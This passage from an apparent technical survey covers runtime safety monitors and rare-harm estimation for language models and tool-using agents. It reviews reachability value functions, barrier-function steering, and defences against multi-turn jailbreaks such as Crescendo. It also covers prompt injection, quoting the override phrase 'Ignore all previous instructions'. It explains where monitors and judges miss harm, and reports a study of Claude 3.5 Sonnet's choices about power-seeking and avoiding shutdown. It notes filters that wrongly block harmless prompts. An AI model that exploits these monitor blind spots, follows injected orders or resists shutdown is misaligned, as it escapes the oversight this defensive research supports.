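A cluster describes a step that an agent has already taken. To prevent harm, a monitor has to act earlier, as the reachability filter does when it blocks a deletion before the payroll is lost. This kind of lookahead has a long history in robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts it with the many language-model guardrails that judge each step only as it comes. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply reachability to a model's activations while it writes. Their method, BRT-Align, is meant to flag an offensive response before the model writes the offensive words.

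### Text generation as a dynamical system

A dynamical system has a state and a rule for what the next state will be. In a language model, every layer stores two vectors for each token so far, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up what came before. Engineers call this store the key–value cache. If h_t is the cache at step t and y_t is the token the model picks, one pass through the network gives

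$$(h_{t+1},\,o_{t+1})=f(h_t,\,y_t),$$

where o_{t+1} contains the scores from which the model picks its next token.

The key-value cache and the latest token together form an exact state, because the model's next scores depend only on them. But the cache grows with every token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each stores 8,192 numbers per token, so each token adds about 262,000 numbers, and 1,000 tokens add 262 million. Like the full history, the cache never returns to an earlier state during a run, and it can't be the input to a value function that takes a fixed number of inputs.

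Karnik and Bansal replace the cache with a single vector z_t, the output of layer 20 for the latest token. In Llama 2 7B, this vector has 4,096 numbers, however long the text gets. They also assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so the same text always continues the same way.

### The value function and the monitor

The failure set comes from a classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If c is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, the margin is

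$$\ell(z_t)=0.5-c(y_0,\ldots,y_t),$$

and the text is in the failure set when the margin is zero or less. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the response. Suppose c is 0.1 now, rises to 0.2 a few words later and ends at 0.9. The margins are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, so the value is already −0.4 while the text still looks harmless.

A small neural network learns to estimate this value from z_t alone. Its training data are the model's own responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 categories of harm. The training target at each token before the last is

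$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\},$$

and at the last token it is the margin itself. Unlike the safety Bellman equation in the disk example, this recursion has no maximum over actions. V estimates where the model is heading if nobody intervenes.

As in the disk example, discounting limits how far ahead the monitor can warn. With γ = 0.99 and a margin that stays at 0.4 until it drops to −0.4, the recursion classifies a state as safe even when failure is certain to occur 69 tokens later.

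While the model writes, the monitor computes V at each token and raises an alarm when V is zero or less. A program can then stop the response or refer it to a person. Karnik and Bansal also tested a simpler version that skips the recursion and trains V at every token to predict the final margin.

BRT-Align can also steer the model. When V is at or below a threshold, the program tries random changes to z_t within a fixed distance and continues from the version with the highest V. These changes can be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the allowed distance was 100, while the longest layer-20 vector had a length of 80.

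### Detection and steering on five models

Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods that also treat generation as a dynamical system. SAP learns a flat-sided region of safe activations and moves the model's states into it. RE-Control learns a value function for the safety of the finished text and follows its gradient. The table gives the monitoring results for Llama 2 7B.

| Monitor | Offensive responses flagged | Inoffensive responses passed |
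|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| BRT-Align with the recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final margin only | 96.0% | 84.0% |

On this model, SAP flagged almost everything and RE-Control flagged nothing, so they are weak baselines for monitoring. Comparing BRT-Align with and without the recursion is more informative. With the recursion, BRT-Align caught a few more offensive responses but raised about 50% more false alarms. About 14% of Llama 2's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. At that rate, 39% of the alarms would be real with the recursion and 50% without it.

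In theory, a value V of zero or less means that an offensive response is inevitable. But the version with the recursion flagged a quarter of the responses that turned out to be inoffensive, so the learned V is an estimate, not a worst-case guarantee. Even a perfect V would only give the worst moment in one predicted continuation, not across all possible continuations.

Karnik and Bansal say the recursion gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. However, their figures for each model measure how far into the response the first flagged token appears, not how far it comes before the offensive words. That position averaged 7 to 12 tokens with the recursion and 10 to 29 with the simpler version. An early flag alone isn't evidence that the monitor predicted the offensive words, since a monitor that flagged every response at its first token would get the best possible score on this measure.

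The steering results cover the BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety prompt sets. In the table, BRT-Align is the version with the recursion. The first three numeric columns show the share of originally offensive responses that became inoffensive. The last two, which come from a single training run, show the share of all responses that were inoffensive.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | All responses, no steering | All responses, BRT-Align |
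|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 48% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

BRT-Align did best on every model and was faster than SAP and RE-Control. But the gains look much smaller over all responses, especially for gpt-oss-20b. SAP and RE-Control each fixed 40% of that model's offensive responses, yet the inoffensive share of all its responses fell from 98.1% to 98.0%. Presumably some inoffensive responses became offensive, which a test that starts only from offensive responses can't detect.

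Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to define the failure set and to grade the steered text, and it doesn't measure whether a response makes sense. In one example they present as a success, steering replaced a violent scene with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Steering also made responses less similar in meaning to their prompts, with the largest drop on Ministral 8B.

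### What one vector leaves out

Under greedy decoding, the next state can be predicted from the whole cache, but not from z_t alone. At each new token, every layer uses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, so two texts with the same z_t can continue differently. Suppose the instructions in one prompt are to end the answer with an insult, and in another to end it with a thank-you. Halfway through the answer, the layer-20 vectors might be nearly the same, while the caches still contain different instructions. A network given only the vector would predict something between the two continuations. The vector does carry information about earlier text, and the detection rates for Llama 2 suggest that it carries a good deal.

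Greedy decoding is a strong assumption because chatbots and agents often sample their tokens. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that one safe response does not show that the model's other responses are safe. If a model's most likely answer is a refusal but 3% of its sampled answers are harmful, there is a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value of an unfinished text as the probability that a sampled completion will be safe. In this example that value would be 0.97, whereas a value based on greedy decoding would reflect only the refusal.

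### Beyond offensive language

The classifier detects only a narrow range of harms. UltraSafety consists of 3,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and these ask for harmful instructions. Yet the classifier labeled at most 4.1% of any model's responses as unsafe. Refusals may explain part of this, but the classifier would probably also label a polite and accurate guide to making a weapon as safe.

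Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use a classifier that judges whether a response is harmful in substance. They learn a barrier function b, which is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones, again from layer 20. Every token of an unsafe response gets the label "unsafe", even the harmless opening words, so b has to predict how the response will turn out. When b signals danger, the program makes the smallest correction to the movement of the activations, u, that satisfies

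$$\nabla b(h)\cdot u+\alpha\,b(h)\ge 0.$$

If b is already negative, this forces it to rise, and a larger α forces a faster rise.

On Ministral 8B, this reduced the average success rate of nine known attacks from 51.2% to 0.8%. An attack that adapts to the defence still succeeded 19.6% of the time, down from 74%. On Gemma 2 9B, its success rate fell from 70% to 53%. Tran and colleagues say the method preserves the models' general abilities, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Increasing α to its highest setting cut the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts that sounded sensitive. Their theorem covers only the activations, and only to the extent that the learned barrier correctly classifies them as safe or unsafe.

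### Barrier functions for conversations

In a conversation, part of the text comes from a user who may be trying to elicit harm over several messages. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, model the conversation one turn at a time. They embed the user's message as u_k and the reply as z_k, and train two networks so that

$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_k),\qquad z_k\approx g(x_k,u_k).$$

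Here x_k is a learned summary, of 768 numbers, of the conversation. Another network computes h(x_{k−1}, u_k), the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the most likely safe rating. Before the model replies, the program filters out the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin.

The barrier function is the highest value of h + η over every message the user might plausibly send next. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if the barrier is negative now and would still be negative after any such message. Nobody can list all those messages, so in training the researchers assume that messages from three known attack methods are the worst possible ones. The proof also assumes that the learned networks describe the conversation correctly.

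They trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5, and it also worked on other models because its input is text instead of activations. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rates of two attacks, ActorAttack from 60% to 3.5% and Crescendo from 56.5% to 26%. But it was extremely sensitive to η. Raising η from 0 to 0.001 lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked many ordinary questions. Scores can also be very close to the boundary. In one example, h was −0.0010 for a harmless question about heist films and 0.0002 for the request for a robbery plan.

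*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter against seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B while evaluating a different defence. The filter reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. ICON's success rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5%, but Chain-of-Attacks fell only from 98.3% to 87.4% and X-Teaming from 90.8% to 85.8%. Crescendo still succeeded 60% of the time, although Hu and colleagues had used it in training. These results suggest that the barrier does not cover every plausible message. The defence by Miah and colleagues, which has the model reason in writing about the whole conversation before it replies, reduced the average to 14.5%.

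### When tool output enters the loop

When an agent runs a command, the environment produces the next stretch of text, so greedy decoding no longer makes the future predictable. A value function then has to combine several possible outcomes. Suppose a command returns a harmless page 95% of the time, after which V is 0.3, and a page with malicious instructions 5% of the time, after which V is −0.4. The average is 0.265, which looks safe, but the worst case is −0.4. A network trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, learns the average.

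The definition of failure also has to change. The log-deletion command with the wrong sign contains nothing offensive, but it is harmful because of what it does to the files. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's living costs. Its guardrail encodes the recent observations and actions, estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on, and replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, because refusing to act can also be dangerous, for instance when a car is heading for an obstacle.

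Pandya and colleagues tested this in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. Guardrails trained on outcomes detected danger more accurately than ones trained on text labels, without hurting task performance. The same guardrail works for different agents because it doesn't need access to their weights. But its value function averages over possible observations, so it can underestimate the danger of a rare but disastrous tool output, as in the example above. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the risk under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the logs, but it uses hand-chosen conditions as states.

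No analysis of the activations can recover a fact that never reached the model. In the earlier example, two servers have lost their recent logs and only one has a backup, but the agent's text is identical on both. If the agent runs the same model with greedy decoding on both servers, every activation is identical too.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a monitor can miss a growing danger when it observes only part of a system's state. Their example has two variables, and the monitor observes only the first, which stays constant. In one run the hidden variable stays at zero. In another it starts slightly above zero and grows without limit, and the system becomes less and less safe. The monitor's readings are the same in both runs, so no calculation from them can tell the runs apart. Checking the monitor's predictions doesn't help either, because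 it predicts the visible variable perfectly.

Mootz and colleagues show that a monitor can still give a useful guarantee if the hidden variables settle down over time and certain other conditions hold. Under the guarantee, true safety falls below zero by at most the sum of two margins. The first reflects errors in predicting the visible part, and the second reflects how much safety can vary between states that look the same to the monitor. For the two servers, the second margin is the whole difference in safety between logs that an operator can restore and logs that are permanently lost.

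A developer can test for this problem in advance. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) estimates the mutual information between a robot's observation X and a safety label Y:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. If backups fail on 5% of servers, H(Y) is 0.29 bits. The mutual information is zero when the text contains no information about the backup, and rises to 0.29 bits if the agent runs a command that reliably checks it. Because the method gives only a lower bound, a low estimate could also mean that the probe was too weak.

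### Unfamiliar states and simulated failures

BRT-Align's network returns a value for any vector, including one unlike anything in its training data. The robot filter by Seo and colleagues guards against unfamiliar inputs by treating transitions it can't predict reliably as failures. They illustrate the danger with a simulated car whose prediction model was trained without examples of the car entering one of the two forbidden zones. When the model simulated the car driving into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

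The imagined result looked perfectly ordinary, so a novelty score on the predicted state would have missed the mistake. Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measure how much they disagree. With u as the disagreement, ε as a threshold and κ as a positive constant, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\,\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

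If ℓ is 0.4, κ is 1, ε is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the margin drops to −0.3 and the filter steers the robot away. The measure u subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, which would matter for tool output because a clock time is unpredictable but harmless. Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out runs so that u stays below it for a chosen share of familiar transitions. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that u will exceed ε for unfamiliar transitions.

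Robotics researchers can also produce failures on purpose. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) generated 5,000 simulated runs of a robot arm, 89% of which broke a safety rule, and used images from them to test whether vision-language models can recognise failures. In simulation, they also trained filters that take the rule as a sentence, such as an instruction not to disturb a particular object. The filters reduced violations and worked to some extent for rules that weren't in their training data. BRT-Align would need a new classifier and a new value function for each kind of harm.

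A developer could do something similar for a command-line agent by letting it delete the wrong logs in a sandbox, recording the result and restoring the files. The backups would have to fail on some sandboxed servers, or the value function would learn that every deletion can be undone.

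## Estimating the chance of unsafe trajectories without a state density

A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will do harm can do without states. It is enough to define the bad event for a whole run, such as "the recent logs are gone and there is no backup", and estimate its probability:

$$p=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,\mathbb{1}\{h\text{ is bad}\}.$$

The sum is over complete trajectories h, and a judge, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides which are bad. In the disk example, p is the 6.7% chance that the reference policy ever loses the payroll. An engineer could estimate p by running the policy many times and counting the losses.

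### What clean runs establish

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs and the judge finds no harm in any of them. If the true chance of harm is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 3,000 harmless runs put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of harm. This bound holds even if no history repeats. In 200 runs of the log-deletion agent, every history was different, so the estimated unseen mass was 1. If none of those runs did harm, they still bound the rate at about 1.5%.

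The bound holds only for the tasks the runs were drawn from, with the same model, prompt, sampling settings and environment. It is also weak at scale, because at a 0.1% rate of harm, an agent with a million runs a day would do harm about 1,000 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million clean runs. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of n outputs almost never contains an example of a behavior whose probability is far below 1/n. Such a sample therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

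Testing each prompt once reveals even less. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

### Searching under a likelihood budget

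In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should search for unsafe runs instead of relying on sampling to find them. Their program, BOA, explores the tree of histories and skips runs that the agent is very unlikely to produce.

All long runs have tiny probabilities, so the cutoff has to depend on length. Let L_n be the average probability of the first n tokens the agent writes, taken over the runs it actually produces. The user picks a small number ε, and a run r of n tokens is within the budget if

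$$P(r)\ge\varepsilon L_n.$$

With ε = 0.001, the search covers runs at least a thousandth as likely as a typical run of the same length. The safety score is the safe share of the probability within the budget:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{r\text{ safe, within budget}}P(r)}{\sum_{r\text{ within budget}}P(r)}.$$

The search works as follows:

1. From the current text, the model proposes up to ten continuations of four tokens each.
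2. To assess a continuation, BOA has the model write on from it five times, for 100 tokens each, and a judge scores the results.
3. BOA extends the continuations. At first it spreads over many different openings, and later it favours the branches that look most dangerous. It drops branches that fall below the budget.
4. When the model finishes a turn with a tool call, the environment runs the tool, and its output starts a new tree. BOA explores these turns level by level.
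5. The judge scores each finished run. Every earlier point gets the average score of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities, and the value at the prompt is the safety score.

BOA counts invalid tool calls as safe without consulting the judge, because they never reach the environment.

The budget applies to each run separately, so the score again depends on wording. Suppose an agent refuses a dangerous request in one fixed sentence 90% of the time and otherwise complies, in 1,000 equally likely wordings of the same length. L_n is then about 0.9², or 0.81, and with ε = 0.001 the cutoff is 0.00081. Each harmful wording has a probability of only 0.0001, so none is within the budget. The safety score is 1, although the agent complies 10% of the time. A smaller ε would include the harmful wordings, but the search would have to cover more runs.

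### What BOA found

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt was searched for up to ten minutes. On the prompts where all four models had behaved safely in a single greedy run, Llama 3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88, so BOA found unsafe runs that the greedy test had missed. Over all 72 prompts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.53 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.52.

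In their experiments, Lin and colleagues report a score that is the fraction of explored runs the judge rated safe, without weighting the runs by probability. Because BOA is designed to explore dangerous branches, the true chance of harm at a score of 0.88 could be much smaller than 12%.

The scores are more useful for comparing defences or attacks. Seven of the cases involved prompt injection, in which text returned by a tool contains new orders for the agent. Telling Qwen2.5 14B not to follow such orders raised its score from 0.42 to 0.93. Without this defence, removing the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" from the attack lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.09. Lin and colleagues suggest that models learned to recognise the phrase during safety training. With only seven cases, small differences between scores mean little.

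The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average. It used about 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama 3.1 70B and 92,900 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose invalid tool calls and retries greatly enlarged the tree. Lin and colleagues estimate that, for most of the models, the search took as much computation as 10 to 20 ordinary samples.

But they compared BOA only with a single greedy run, not with 10 or 20 sampled runs. If 12% of an agent's runs really were unsafe, 20 samples would include at least one unsafe run 92% of the time. BOA should have a larger advantage for rarer behaviour, but these experiments don't measure it.

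### Estimating outcomes too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton studied a much simpler problem, which later work has built on. They asked how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Their models had only one to four layers, so they could run each on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

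Importance sampling did best. It draws examples from an altered distribution q in which the event is common, and corrects for the change:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{P(h)}{q(h)}\,\mathbb{1}\{h\text{ is bad}\}\Big].$$

Suppose the log-deletion agent types the wrong sign once in 1,000 runs, and an altered version does so half the time. Of 1,000 altered runs, about 500 contain the mistake. Each of these is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. A sample of 1,000 ordinary runs has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

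Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. One method splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs give n² artificial examples. It did worse than importance sampling, but it can work without finding any input that triggers the event.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Without that correction, the recombination method did best when underestimates were penalized especially heavily, because it tended to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a new method usually did better. It multiplies the chances of passing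 each of a series of thresholds leading to the event. *SCARCE* (2026) similarly multiplies larger probabilities, using embeddings to define the intermediate steps, and applies this approach to jailbreaks among mostly harmless queries.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers, where the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. They added a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The risk depended heavily on how they phrased the question. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one paraphrase of that question.

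As with an old policy's logs, the weights become more uneven as runs get longer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model with a KL penalty at every token and tighten the penalty when the weights become too uneven. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, ordinary sampling needed over 800 times as much compute as the method, even including training. For some events with probabilities above 10⁻⁴, training used more compute than it saved.

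Yang and colleagues are motivated by agents that delete databases or leak data, but their tests used small models and passages of at most 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token. They also warn that the altered model may concentrate on only some of the ways an event can happen. Suppose half of an agent's harmful runs involve the wrong sign and half the wrong directory. If the altered model almost never chooses the wrong directory, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and the weights will not show the error.

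Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program pauses generation at intervals and sorts the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in sparse groups, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If one of eight equally weighted unfinished answers looks dangerous, the program might continue four copies of it with weight 1/32 each, and four answers drawn from the other seven with weight 7/32 each.

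The estimate is unbiased however the program groups histories, so a bad grouping only adds noise, whereas in an occupancy penalty it can hide harm. The noise can be severe. In a test on toxic stories with a true rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repeats. The best grouping used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later. Its estimates averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so a single estimate could still be far off.

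### Forecasting from a smaller test

An agent will usually handle far more queries after release than its developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest risk among those queries from a small sample. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then transform each probability p into a score,

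$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among more queries.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of this probability by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

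Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling many answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute.

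They also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 18 points. Choosing an answer is much easier to measure than carrying out an action with tools.

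Angell and colleagues replaced the single-sentence measure with their own estimates of harmful answers. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased questions, they reliably predicted the worst risks in the rest. In both papers, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes in the kind of query, and that their forecasts covered increases of at most a thousandfold. Such forecasts could be wrong if attackers adapt to the model or users give an agent new kinds of work.

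### An index that counts paths

Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, proposes a formal theory of agent search that treats safety and reachability together. Its safety part is a "safety envelope", a list of the transitions an agent may make. Its measure of reachability starts from N_k, the number of allowed paths of k steps from state f to state g:

$$P_{f,g}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}N_k(f,g)\,x^k.$$

The coverage index is 1 − x_c, where x_c is the smallest x between 0 and 1 at which this sum reaches 1. If two paths of two steps lead to g, then 2x² = 1, so x_c is 0.71 and the index is 0.29. More paths or shorter ones raise the index.

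The index isn't a usable measure of risk for language agents. It counts allowed paths regardless of how likely the agent is to take them, so a step that the agent takes once in a million runs counts as much as one it takes half the time. To define the envelope, someone must also have already separated safe transitions from unsafe ones. When states are full histories, only one path leads to each, so the sum is xᵏ and the index is zero for every later history, harmful or not.

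Song tested the theory on small grids and on a search for mathematical formulas. The tests supported the assumption that agents rarely return to earlier states, but they didn't measure harm.

### What a judge can miss

Estimating a bad event directly still gives the probability of reaching a failure set, as in visitation-based safety, but it loses the warning of unfamiliar conditions that a novelty alarm can provide. A judge that checks only which logs are gone would pass the earlier run in which the agent also switched off the nightly backup. If backups stop working after the tests, the 3/n bound no longer applies, but the estimate won't reflect the change.

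The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. If a judge misses half of all harmful runs, 3,000 runs without an alarm bound the rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it misses an entire kind of harm, no number of runs gives a bound for that kind. When harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as they do with novelty alarms, and make the estimate much too high. A search that favours runs the judge rates as harmful will tend to collect its false alarms too, so people have to check what it finds. A program that can inspect the files directly is a more reliable judge than a model reading the transcript.

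Developers can partly make up for an incomplete definition of harm by keeping the runs and judging them again when someone identifies a new danger. This works for both ordinary samples and the weighted ensemble. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, the true rate was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and the best estimate from the existing samples was 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. Two methods that concentrate on the original event, including the one by Angell and colleagues, estimated less than half the true rate because they had rarely sampled the newly included stories.

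### Access to the model and a repeatable environment

The table shows what each method would need, besides a judge, for an agent that uses tools. Only BOA has been tested on such an agent. The other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Access to the model | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | The ability to run it | A fresh copy for each run |
| BOA | Token probabilities | Copies restored to the middle of a run |
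| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Weights and token probabilities | A fresh copy for each run |
| Weighted ensemble | The ability to continue any unfinished text, and activations for the best groupings | Copies restored to the middle of a run |

A developer who can use a model only through a company's interface may therefore be limited to ordinary sampling. BOA and the weighted ensemble also have to try several continuations from the same point. If one branch deletes a directory, the program must restore the server before trying the next, but it can't restore a live website or unsend an email.

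Random tool output is a separate problem for BOA, which treats each tool's reply as fixed. If a web page contains malicious instructions 5% of the time, the search will probably include only the harmless version. Importance sampling can handle this randomness because the environment's probabilities cancel in the weights, as they do in the occupancy ratio over histories. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with a simulated user, but they haven't tested this.

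Every method, like a value function trained in a sandbox, needs a test environment in which backups fail as often as they do in practice. If backups always work in the test environment, the estimated rate of permanent loss is zero, however many runs the developer makes.
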